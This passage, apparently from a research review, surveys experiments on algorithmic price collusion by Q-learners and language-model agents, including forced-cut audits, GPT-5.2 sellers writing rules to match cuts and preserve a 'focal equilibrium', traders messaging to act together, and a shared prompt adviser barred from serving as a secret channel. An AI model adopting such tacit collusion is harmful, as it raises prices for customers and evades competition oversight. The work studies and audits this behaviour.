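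The objection about time is harder to answer. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to its discounted profit, but the programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. In the first 165 rounds they choose prices almost entirely at random, and they earn more than competitive sellers only because most of the prices on their list are above the competitive one. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, in the journal *Management Science*, adds that both firms have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule tested did better. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to synchronise their software this closely.

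A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the training only partly carries over to rivals the program has not met. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, profits fell from 85 per cent of the scale to about 20 per cent. Profits then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that could still be thousands of rounds.

These objections make it doubtful that two firms would start colluding by accident after installing Q-learners. They matter less to the question of where collusion comes from, because even by den Boer and colleagues' count, more than two in five runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, and none of those programs had seen a human example.

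### Trading programs and petrol stations

In the same market, high profits can also come from learning failures under some conditions and from punishment under others. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which the speculators are learning programs with private information about what an asset is worth. An aggressive trade moves the price and reveals some of that information, so the speculators jointly earn more if they all trade cautiously. They learned to do so without communicating, and earned more than they would have by competing.

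When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset's value, the programs relied on price-trigger strategies. Each program trades cautiously until the price moves in a way that suggests someone else has traded aggressively, and then trades aggressively itself. Otherwise the profits came from a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. An aggressive trade sometimes does badly through bad luck, and a program that drops it too soon never learns that it is profitable on average. It makes sense that random trading matters, since it both hides a rival's aggressive trade and causes the bad luck. An investigator who saw only the profits could not tell whether they came from a cartel-like strategy or a learning bias the programs all shared.

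Outside simulations, the best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, years before GPT-4 existed. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied the software's effect on margins, the gap between a station's selling price and its costs. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became available.

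Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software just when its local market is changing. The study therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt but has little to do with local conditions.

Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it. If the software had merely been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, but it does not show how. Calvano and colleagues note that field studies like this one typically can't identify the mechanism. The programs may have punished price cuts, or they may have settled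 on high prices and failed to find better ones.

### What language models bring

Pricing programs can therefore charge above the competitive level, and even punish a price cut, without having read any text. Language models may still arrive at high prices in a different way than Q-learners do.

GPT-4 agents reach high prices faster than Q-learners do. After 300 rounds, the length of a GPT-4 run, a Q-learner with the settings described above has updated fewer than one in ten of its table entries and has picked more than 99 per cent of its prices at random.

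GPT-4 had no further training during those rounds, so its head start must come from what it had already learned, though not necessarily from the habits of businesspeople. It may have benefited simply from the common knowledge that shops charge more than cost. Some of the Q-learner's slowness comes from its table, which treats 1.74 and 1.78 as unrelated prices. A program that treats similar prices as likely to earn similar profits needs far fewer rounds, whether or not it has been trained on text. Work by Frick, which Calvano and colleagues cite, found that another kind of learning program learned to collude much faster than Q-learners, also without human examples.

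The Q-learners and the GPT-4 sellers also seem to respond differently to price cuts. The Q-learners answered a rival's small cut with a much larger one. When a rival made a lasting cut, the GPT-4 sellers eventually matched only about a fifth of it, by Fish and colleagues' estimates. The two may therefore sustain similar prices in different ways, with the Q-learners relying on punishment and the GPT-4 sellers on a looser response to rivals' prices.

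These results suggest that filtering business text out of a model's training data may not be enough to prevent high prices, since a program that learns only from profit can reach them too. For Q-learners, the right remedy depends on the cause. If a program overcharges because it stopped exploring too early, better exploration should lower its prices. If it punishes price cuts, better learning may only make it collude more reliably, so penalties are the remaining option. Removing the program's memory of past prices worked in the 2020 experiment, but a firm can hardly hide prices from its rivals while showing them to customers.

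## Do language models punish a rival that cuts its price?

The GPT-4 sellers seemed to respond weakly to each other's prices, but that estimate is based on price changes that happened to occur. In October 2026, Tran and Yu published a more direct test that used forced price cuts. They tested thirteen language models given only a prompt and four small ones that they had trained further by trial and error.

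High prices alone do not show that a model punishes rivals, and neither do prices that move together. Tran and Yu showed this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They used Fish and colleagues' prompt but changed the goal so that only the current round's profit counted, which gave the model no reason to punish a rival. It priced near the competitive level. Fish and colleagues' regression had given 0.103 for GPT-4, which they read as consistent with reward and punishment, yet the same regression gave 0.21 for gpt-oss-20b.

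### One forced cut in a copied market

The main part of Tran and Yu's four-part audit is the forced price cut. The experimenters copy a running market, including each agent's price history and notes. In the copy, they lower one seller's next price for a single round, and they let the original market continue unchanged. The rival's response to the cut is the difference between its prices in the two markets.

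Language models choose their words partly at random, so the two markets could diverge even without a price cut. To prevent this, the experimenters give both markets the same random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices. When they copied a market without forcing a cut, a model on their own servers gave identical answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. OpenAI's models, called through the company's service, did so in only 23 to 45 per cent, which makes their results noisier but does not bias them.

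Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and in the copy one of them cuts its price by 10 per cent, to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit. At this price, a seller that only maximises its current profit would lower its price by about 0.43 per unit of the cut, so a response has to be larger than that to count as punishment.

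Under the demand formula from the worked example, each seller earns 0.328 a round when both charge 1.81, and a seller that undercuts earns 0.367. That seller then returns to 1.81, and its profit in the second round depends on how the rival responds. The last column gives its total gain over the two rounds as a multiple of the competitive profit of 0.223, with the second round discounted at 0.95.

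| Rival's response per unit | Rival's next price | Cheat's next profit | Total gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reaction) | 1.81 | 0.328 | +0.18 |
| 0.43 (ordinary competitor) | 1.73 | 0.286 | 0.00 |
| 1 (full match) | 1.63 | 0.230 | −0.24 |

One round of matching is therefore enough to leave the seller that made this cut worse off than if it had kept its price. Tran and Yu count matching as enforcement whatever its cause, so a seller that only copies its rival's last price can pass their test. The test can show that a cartel would hold, but not why the agent behaves as it does.

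### Placebos, currencies and agents told to punish

The other three parts help explain why an agent responds to a price cut. Placebos are agents with no reason to collude, such as a seller whose goal covers only the current round. If a placebo responds to a cut as strongly as the real agent does, the response is not a punishment.

Changing the currency reveals fixed pricing rules, as it did with the constant markup of half a unit. But a price index that stays the same after the change is not proof of any strategy.

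Tran and Yu also used a trading market, where the equivalent change is in market depth. Two traders privately learn what an asset is worth, other investors trade at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total of all orders. A large order moves the price against the trader who places it, so the two traders earn most jointly if both hold back. More random trading makes the market deeper and hides their orders better, and they should increase their orders in proportion. Suppose instead that each always orders $b$ units per unit of the asset's value, whatever the depth $s$. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, they then land at

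$$4\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right).$$

With $b=0.88$, this is about −6 in a thin market ($s=0.5$) and 1.5 in a deep one ($s=2$), so the same habit looks fiercely competitive in one market and like a cartel in the other.

Finally, the experimenters checked that the audit detects punishment by agents known to punish. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a round at the competitive price. It responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money. Q-learners, which punish without instructions, responded by 1.30. However, the audit failed to detect punishment among traders who could see only the total of all orders. Random trading kept triggering their instruction to retaliate, so their response to a real breach could not be distinguished from the noise. A finding of no punishment therefore means less where agents cannot see what their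 rival did, though in the pricing market they always can.

### Most prompted models follow rules about numbers

Six open models set prices under a plain prompt that asked for the highest total profit and mentioned neither competition nor punishment.

| Model | Price index | Index with all amounts ×10 | Profit relative to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
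| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.78 |

(The profits are those in the original currency.) An outside observer would probably suspect Mistral-7B and Phi-4 of colluding in the first currency but not in the second, though the incentives were the same. The two smallest Qwen models charged so much that they earned less than competing firms would. Only Qwen3-32B responded to a forced price cut more strongly than an ordinary competitor would (0.51 per unit), and its response was nearly the same (0.48) when only the current round counted.

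Tran and Yu call this anchoring, meaning that the models keep using certain numbers whatever the unit. Those numbers may well come from training text, where goods that cost a dollar sell at familiar prices, but that would not make anchoring a corporate strategy. GPT-4 adjusted its prices to the currency in the earlier experiment, so anchoring is not universal. A firm can easily test for it by rerunning a simulated market in another unit before using an agent with real customers.

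In the trading market, models that did not reason step by step placed nearly the same orders whether the market was thin or deep. Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in the thin market and 1.37 in the deep one, close to what the formula gives for a constant order. Its orders depended more on the prompt than on whether it had a rival. Telling a lone trader that others might also know the asset's value raised its orders per unit of value by 0.30, while adding a real rival without changing the wording made no clear difference.

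GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning is easier to mistake for a colluder. It held back at both depths, with indices of 1.21 and 1.39, as a trader in a stable cartel would. But it did not react when its rival traded aggressively, and it ordered about half of what it would have ordered alone whether it had one rival or two. Across 140 tests on traders without instructions to punish, only two responses were significantly above zero, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance.

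### GPT-5.2 matches cuts but seldom reaches a cartel

Tran and Yu then used the profit prompt and the two memory files from the GPT-4 experiment. Two gpt-oss models priced close to the competitive level. Of the nine prompted pricing models, only GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort punished a price cut. When one seller cut its price by 10 per cent, the other lowered its price in the next round by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller that only maximises its current profit. The three forced cuts in each run are not independent of one another, but the response is still at least 0.77 when each run counts as a single observation.

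Matching price cuts did not reliably raise the sellers' profits above the competitive level. In two of eight runs they settled at cartel-like prices, with indices of 0.75 and 0.88, and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. In another run both stuck at 2.56, far above the monopoly price, and earned only 61 per cent of the competitive profit. Matching keeps prices at whatever level the two sellers reach, even one this bad for them. Two runs settled at low prices, one left the sellers at very different prices, and in two the prices were still falling at the end. The average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.41, so the sellers may have gained nothing overall.

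In 9 of the 16 final plans files, the agents wrote an instruction to match a rival's lower price, at least within some range. One instruction was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and another gave the purpose as "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu compare the rule to a shop's promise to match any lower price. Such promises are familiar in retail, and economists have long written about how they can keep prices up, so GPT-5.2 could have picked up the rule from text about either retail or economics.

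Two results suggest that GPT-5.2 matched price cuts because it reasoned about incentives, not out of habit. In six fresh runs with a goal that covered only the current round, the model priced at an index of 0.01 and lowered its price by 0.45 for each unit of a rival's cut, about what an ordinary competitor would do. In the earlier result, the same change of goal made the model stop matching cuts in full. That result is weaker evidence by itself because it covers four cuts in one rebuilt market, which the experimenters picked for its high prices. In both cases, the model may simply have obeyed the new goal.

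Reasoning effort alone does not explain why GPT-5.2 matched its rival's price cuts. At the same high setting, gpt-oss-20b lowered its price by only 0.05 for each unit its rival cut. GPT-5.2 set prices only in runs with the memory files, so the files may also have contributed by giving it somewhere to store its rule.

### Two experiments on the same model

Fish and colleagues say their findings hold for GPT-5.2. Their apparent disagreement with Tran and Yu is mostly a difference in what each team counts as collusion. Fish and colleagues' GPT-5.2 sellers earned 1.22 times the competitive profit on average, well inside the interval that Tran and Yu report. Average prices were above the competitive level in both experiments, which is enough for collusion in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

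The designs differ in ways that could matter too:

- Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 21 times, and Tran and Yu eight times.
- The original design lasts 300 rounds and averages the last 50. The rerun stopped at 100 and averaged rounds 51 to 100, when some prices had not settled.
- The original design varies the currency. The rerun of GPT-5.2 used only the original amounts.
- Fish and colleagues inferred the fear of punishment from a regression and from plans they implanted in GPT-4 agents. Tran and Yu forced cuts.

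The forced price cuts support Fish and colleagues' findings on punishment for GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so their results do not settle the question for that model.

### What the agents write about retaliation

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. That fell to 2 per cent when only the current round counted, so this model at least talked about retaliation under the same conditions in which it retaliated.

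Among the open models, what the models wrote was a poor guide to how they priced. Qwen3-8B, when it reasoned step by step, mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of its responses, but when a rival was forced to cut its price, it followed no more than an ordinary competitor would. An investigator reading its notes would have wrongly suspected it of deterring price cuts. In the trading market, Tran and Yu searched 382,700 notes and reasoning traces from traders that had not been told to punish. The word "punish" appeared 48 times, always in reference to market losses.

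The experimenters also let some traders exchange short messages. Excluding messages sent when the asset was worth nothing, between 79 and 84 per cent of the Qwen3-8B messages they judged proposed acting together. None threatened a response to aggressive trading, and no trader responded when the experimenters forced its rival to trade aggressively. As with GPT-4's imaginary production team, the traders used the language of business partners but did not act in the way needed to sustain a partnership.

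### What profit teaches a small model

All the agents so far learned only from their prompts. Tran and Yu also trained models on profit, using reinforcement learning. In their main method, the model plays the same 16-round market eight times. For each price, the training program adds up the profit that followed, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, and compares the total with the average for that round across the eight plays. It then makes the model more likely to choose the prices that did better than average. If all eight plays have the same prices and profits, no price does better than average and the model learns nothing.

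Most of these runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is tiny by commercial standards. Before training, it typically charged 8.60 for a product that cost 1, and it earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit. What it learned depended on its opponent in training. The table shows how it behaved after training, when the experimenters paired it with a copy of itself.

| Training opponent | Usual price | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
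|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | No, the price is already near the competitive level |
| A seller that copies the model's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | Yes, in all three training runs |
| A seller that keeps cheating | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | 1.49 in the first run | 1.00 in those seven | No in four of the nine, yes in three |

The model arrived at the constant markup described earlier when it played against a copy of itself. The second opponent plays tit-for-tat, which here means charging whatever the model charged in the previous round. Undercutting this opponent raises the model's profit for one round and lowers it afterward, so the model learned not to cut its price. But it never had to respond to a price cut, because this opponent never cuts first. When two copies of this trained model play each other, both charge twice their cost because they learned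 not to undercut the tit-for-tat opponent, even though either could now undercut the other without being punished.

The third opponent charges the monopoly price but, from the third round on, undercuts it by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. The model learned to match this opponent's last price, whether it had gone up or down. Matching was profitable because the opponent soon returned to the monopoly price, but it did not stop the undercutting. When two copies of the model played each other, however, the same rule could make undercutting unprofitable. Rival firms could end up in this position if they bought the same software, even if it was trained only to cope with discounts.

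The copies enforced their price in only four of nine training runs, and narrowly in two of those. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere between 14 and 79 per cent. In three other runs, the copies responded to a cut by taking turns as the cheaper seller, and the one that cut first gained from it. In the last two, they drove each other's prices down to cost or below. Even where the copies enforced their price of 2.00, a cut of up to 5 per cent was generally profitable, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and a slightly lower price benefits both sellers. Other small models trained against the same opponent enforced a high price in three of nine runs.

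The deterred pair and the enforcing pair charge the same price and earn almost the same profit. Their prices rarely change, so a regression can't distinguish them either. The difference matters a lot when choosing a remedy. A firm could break up the deterred pair by letting one seller discover that undercutting is profitable, but this wouldn't work on the enforcing pair because the other seller would match the cut.

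### The price war that training missed

The model had a better response to the cheating opponent than matching its price. If the model answered a cheat with a price at least 0.1 below both the opponent's price and the competitive price, the opponent stopped cheating for ten rounds. This price war cost about 27 per cent of one round's competitive profit. Early in a 16-round market, it would have earned back about one round's competitive profit more than matching did.

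The model did not learn to punish a price cut with a price war in any of the nine training runs. In each run, it tried a price war in only 5 to 23 of roughly 40,000 responses to a rival's price cut, too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. It is not clear that larger models would do better. Four Qwen3 models without this training, with up to 32 billion parameters, started a price war twice in 31,543 responses.

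Matching a rival's price is easier for a model to find by chance than a price war, because the prompt includes the rival's last price but not the price needed for a war. To see how readily the trained models copy a number, Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt. That price is low enough for a price war against any cheat. Of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, 16 opened at exactly 1.34 at least 97 per cent of the time. Nobody had cheated yet, so they were not retaliating.

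Q-learners, which try every price, did discover the price war. Against the same opponent, 49 of 50 learned to use it in at least a tenth of their answers, but they needed three million rounds, about 30 times as many as the language model had. When they had closer to the language model's number of rounds, only one of 50 used it at all.

The language model could learn to answer a rival's price cut with a price war once the experimenters made it try. They replaced one in ten of its responses to a cut with a price war and rewarded these as if the model had chosen them. In all four training runs, the model then started price wars in 30 to 58 per cent of its own responses. When the forced wars took place but did not count in training, it learned nothing from them. In three of the four runs, copies of the trained model started price wars only in situations like those in training, such as early in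 a market or after a cut from the monopoly price. At the price where they settled, they only matched a 10 per cent cut, and the cut was profitable.

This shows how imitation of text and training on profit can together shape an agent's behavior. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model starts with strategies that its earlier training made likely, and training on profit then selects among them. If a larger model already tends to match price cuts because its training text describes sellers who do, training on profit could quickly strengthen that tendency. If the model never tries a strategy, it may not learn it, however profitable the strategy would be. Changing the training text could therefore affect even an agent that later learns from profit alone, which the results for Q-learners could not show.

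The experiment does not show that these habits come from writing about business, though. Much has been written about price wars, yet the models hardly ever started one. They readily repeated a number from the prompt or settled on a round one, such as twice their cost. Companies do use round markups, but a general tendency of language models to anchor on numbers explains this just as well. To show that the text causes these habits, researchers would have to change the text the models learn from and then repeat the market training.

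The small size of the models is another reason for caution. The largest that Tran and Yu trained had 4 billion parameters, and each trained on about 100,000 rounds of a market with one simple opponent. The price war was also unusually hard to discover, because a price even slightly too high to count as a war did not deter the rival at all. The model might have learned to retaliate against a rival that gave way gradually.

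### Prompts rewritten for profit

A firm can also improve an agent by letting software revise its prompt, without retraining the model. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2. Two sellers competed for 30 rounds in each of four markets whose customers gradually became more or less sensitive to price. GPT-5.2 then read each seller's records in turn and rewrote a page of general advice, which both sellers received the next time they competed. It did this three times, under instructions not to include specific prices or use the page as a secret channel.

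The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before they received any advice. With advice, their prices became steadier and each seller's profit came closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing, though their total profit did not change significantly. The improvement also appeared in four markets that were not used to revise the advice. The statistical evidence is modest. Profits were significantly closer to the monopoly level after the third revision than at the start (p = 0.03), but with several revisions compared on two measures, one such result could be due to chance.

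The second version of the advice was to "ratchet" the price upwards when the competitor's price drifted up, keeping a steady gap. This is close to how business writers describe following a price leader. It is also sound advice for a seller that isn't trying to collude, since the best price for the current round rises with the rival's. The third version recommended pricing clearly below the leading seller, which would pull prices down if both sellers kept trying to do it. So the wording alone doesn't explain why prices became steadier.

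The set-up itself may have helped keep prices steadier. Both sellers read the same page of advice, written by a program that had both sellers' records and was set up to raise their combined profit. Competing firms that shared an adviser like this would already have given up much of their independence. Tian did not force either seller to cut its price, so the steadier prices could have come from a threat of punishment or from both sellers following the same advice. A fairer test of whether prompt optimisation leads to collusion would give each seller its own adviser, set up to raise only that seller's profit.

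## The same payoffs with a different story, language or model

Telling a pricing agent that its competitor is an old friend does not change what either would earn at any price. If the agent then charges more, incentives alone cannot explain the increase. Experimenters can run the same kind of test by translating the prompt or giving it to a different model. A change in behaviour does not prove imitation, because the agent may have taken the new story as a new instruction or as a clue to what its rival will do.

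### One dilemma told twice

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran this test on games much simpler than a market. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing what the other will do. A player's own points were:

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Choose C | 5 | 2 |
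| Choose D | 10 | 3 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 10 instead of 5 if the other cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 3, while each would have got 5 if both had cooperated. Two sellers face the same problem when they choose, for a single round, whether to hold the monopoly price or undercut it, so cooperating in the dilemma corresponds to colluding in the market.

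In one version, the model plays a chief executive about to meet the head of another firm and is told to choose the strategy that brings "the largest profit to your firm". In another, it plays one of two friends choosing between codes of conduct and is told to pick the one "most beneficial for your friendship". In both versions, the players meet only once and cannot communicate beforehand. Lorè and Heydari ran each version 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, an open model from Meta, all of which are now several generations old.

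They also rearranged the payoffs to make three other games. In Snowdrift, a player who cooperates alone gets 3 points, more than the 2 each player gets if both defect. In Stag Hunt, a player gets the most (10) if both cooperate, but the least (2) by cooperating alone. In Prisoner's Delight, a player gets more by cooperating whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

Lorè and Heydari published the cooperation rates as charts. The percentages below are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues read them off those charts for *Same Game, Different Story* (2026). In each cell, the first figure is for the chief executives and the second is for the friends.

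| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag Hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

GPT-4 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when cast as a chief executive, but did so 99 per cent of the time when cast as a friend. Stories shift people's behaviour in the same direction. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in which people cooperated more when the game's name suggested a community than when it referred to Wall Street. But GPT-4's shift is so large that it looks more like a stereotype of businesspeople and friends than the way either group behaves.

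The story about friends was an extreme case. Lorè and Heydari also framed the games as a diplomatic summit, a negotiation over environmental rules and a talk between colleagues competing for promotion. Across all five stories, GPT-4's choices depended more on the game than on the story, while GPT-3.5's depended more on the story. Yet GPT-3.5's choices changed least between the chief executives and the friends, because it mostly defected in both, even in Prisoner's Delight, where defecting always loses points. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain one of these choices, it wrote that 2 points were more than 3. So an agent's choices can stay the same when the story changes even if it hasn't understood the payoffs.

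### What a story implies about the other player

An economist might object that responding to a story can be rational. Friends probably cooperate more often than rival executives do, so the story is evidence about what the other player will choose. A player that reasons about incentives should use that evidence.

This objection fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever a player expects the other to do, but it may be right in Stag Hunt. If $q$ is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating in Stag Hunt earns $2+8q$ on average and defecting earns $3+2q$, so cooperating is better when $q$ is above one sixth. A story that makes the other player seem more likely to cooperate is therefore a good reason to cooperate.

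In Snowdrift, the same reasoning leads to the opposite prediction. Cooperating earns $3+2q$ and defecting earns $2+8q$, so cooperating is better only when $q$ is below one sixth. A player that expects a friend to cooperate should therefore defect, but GPT-4 went from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. Beliefs about the friend cannot explain this change if the model was trying to maximise its own points.

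It may not have been, though, because the goal in one prompt is the firm's profit and in the other it is what is best for a friendship, so a model that just follows instructions would also have switched. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice in the friends version, GPT-4 gave the fact that the friends would choose only once as a reason to cooperate. That is an odd reason if the model is weighing incentives, since a single meeting leaves no chance of punishment, but it makes sense if the goal is the friendship.

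A cleaner comparison would keep the goal the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) comes closer to this with two prompts that both ask the model to maximise its total points over ten rounds. One describes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the other describes a choice between cooperating fairly with someone and exploiting them. Even here, a model might avoid the option described as exploiting someone because post-training taught it to be considerate, rather than because it is copying businesspeople.

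In a repeated market, the objection is harder to dismiss, because a seller's best price depends on what it expects from its rival. If a prompt describes two family shops that have been neighbours for decades, an agent might reasonably expect the other shop to keep its price unchanged, and so do the same. It would have learned from human text how such shopkeepers behave and worked out its own best response.

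The remedy depends on why the story changes the agent's behavior. A firm could correct a mistaken belief by showing the agent what its rival actually charges, but that would do little for an agent that is playing a friendly shopkeeper. Experimenters could test which explanation is right by giving agents different stories and the same rival. If the story only shapes their expectations, its effect should fade as the agents see more of the rival's prices.

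### Do newer models still respond to the story?

Newer studies mostly report smaller effects, but they change different things. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared realistic stories with and without explicit payoffs. Averaged over 14 models, adding the payoffs raised the share of choices that fit self-interested equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share that were best for the group by 10.6 points. With payoffs and no story, the vast majority of the models defected in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the equilibrium.

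These shifts are far smaller than GPT-4's, though an average over many models can hide large changes in a few. Superficial features can matter as much as payoffs. In a game where two players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered the models' success by 10.5 points.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that calling a public goods game a community project hardly changed how AI agents played it. In this game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. The agents, which included Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, contributed an average of 18.71 tokens out of 20 with the technical wording and 18.79 with the story. But the story version was run only once, and contributions so close to the maximum have little room to rise. The paper also didn't test a business story, which would have been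 a more interesting comparison for collusion.

Reasoning models can still be influenced by the story. *SODE* (2026) measured how differently models treat different kinds of opponent in repeated games. Changing the framing raised this measure from 0.53 to 0.80 for a reasoning model but had little effect on a model trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning model may have used the story to interpret its opponents, which would be more like a rational response than role-play.

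None of these studies repeats the comparison between chief executives and friends, so it is too early to say that models have become less sensitive to the story. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a current model's behavior would change as much with the story as GPT-4's did in 2023.

### One market in English and Portuguese

Translating a prompt is a useful variation because a good translation changes neither the agent's goal nor what it knows about its rival. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, tried this in a market with two sellers. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in both languages and Sabiá-3, which the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained further on Brazilian material, in Portuguese only.

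Each seller has a cost of 2 per unit and sells

$$q_i=1400-200p_i+100p_j$$

units, where $p_i$ is its own price and $p_j$ its rival's. The competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price 8. Each seller earns 3,200 a round at the first and 3,600 at the second, so perfect collusion adds only an eighth to profits. The agents saw the last 20 rounds and could revise their strategies every 20 rounds. In one set of simulations the prompt also encouraged them to explore prices actively in search of more profit.

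| Model and language | Prompt | Median prices | Average profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | Neutral | 6.80 and 6.20 | 3,171 and 3,184 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Neutral | 7.10 and 7.00 | 3,546 and 3,443 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Neutral | 7.49 and 7.36 | 3,430 and 3,421 |
| Gemini, English | Explore | 7.30 and 7.30 | 3,331 and 3,411 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Explore | 8.30 and 8.30 | 3,555 and 3,560 |
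| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Explore | 7.01 and 8.90 | 4,413 and 2,208 |

Gemini charged more in Portuguese with both prompts. With the neutral prompt, its Portuguese prices were also steadier, which helps explain the profits. The English-language sellers' median prices were above the competitive level, but they changed their prices so much that they earned slightly less than competing firms would. These sellers therefore made no collusive profit, although Neves and Bussmann describe the outcomes as tacit collusion.

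The Sabiá-3 sellers with the exploring prompt are the clearest case of agents ignoring their incentives. One charged about 7 and the other about 8.90, well above the monopoly price. The higher-priced seller earned about 2,200 a round, but by the demand formula it could have earned about 3,600 by charging 6.25. It neither lowered its price toward its rival's nor punished the rival.

There is little evidence that the higher Portuguese prices reflect Brazilian business habits. Neves and Bussmann base their comparison on runs they chose as representative. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, runs with an identical prompt settled at quite different prices, so one run in each language can't show whether a difference is due to language or chance. The order also reversed when the sellers could talk to each other. Gemini's median prices were then about 6.80 in English and only 4.95 and 5.44 in Portuguese,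 below the competitive price, although the text of Neves and Bussmann's article claims that Portuguese did better in this condition too.

The exploring prompt changed prices at least as much as the language did, which fits the earlier finding that small changes in wording matter. Isolating the effect of language would require many runs per language and carefully checked translations. *FAIRGAME* (2025) used simpler games with four models in five languages, and native speakers corrected the machine translations.

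### Eleven mixes of four models

The other way to keep the payoffs fixed is to keep the same prompt and change the model. Jun Yeong Lee did this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using the market from the worked example with four sellers instead of two. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee turned off their step-by-step reasoning where possible, set it to the lowest level otherwise, and gave them a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt.

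Lee tested eleven kinds of market, each with four sellers. In four of them, all the sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one model and two used another, and in the last, each seller used a different model. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times for 200 rounds and averaged the last 50 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives profits on the same scale as for the Q-learners, where 0 is the competitive profit.

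| Sellers | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
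| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |

In 14 of the GPT sellers' 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so their low profits did not come from competition. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers.

Simple imitation of business text doesn't easily explain such large differences. The four models presumably learned from much of the same web text and received the same prompt, yet they priced very differently. Companies don't disclose enough to rule out differences in the training text. But something else about each model, perhaps its post-training or size, must affect how much of what it learned from that text shows up in its prices.

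Incentive reasoning does not explain the results well either. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. The prompt stated a cost of 1.00 and allowed prices from 0 to 5, so Claude's opening price could be two and a half times the cost or the middle of the range. Lee never varied these numbers or the currency, so the results don't show whether the models were anchoring on them.

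Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and, except with GPT, often stayed at the level they had reached. In four runs, all the Gemini sellers kept their price at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, though a seller seeking profit would have tried a lower price. Their notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

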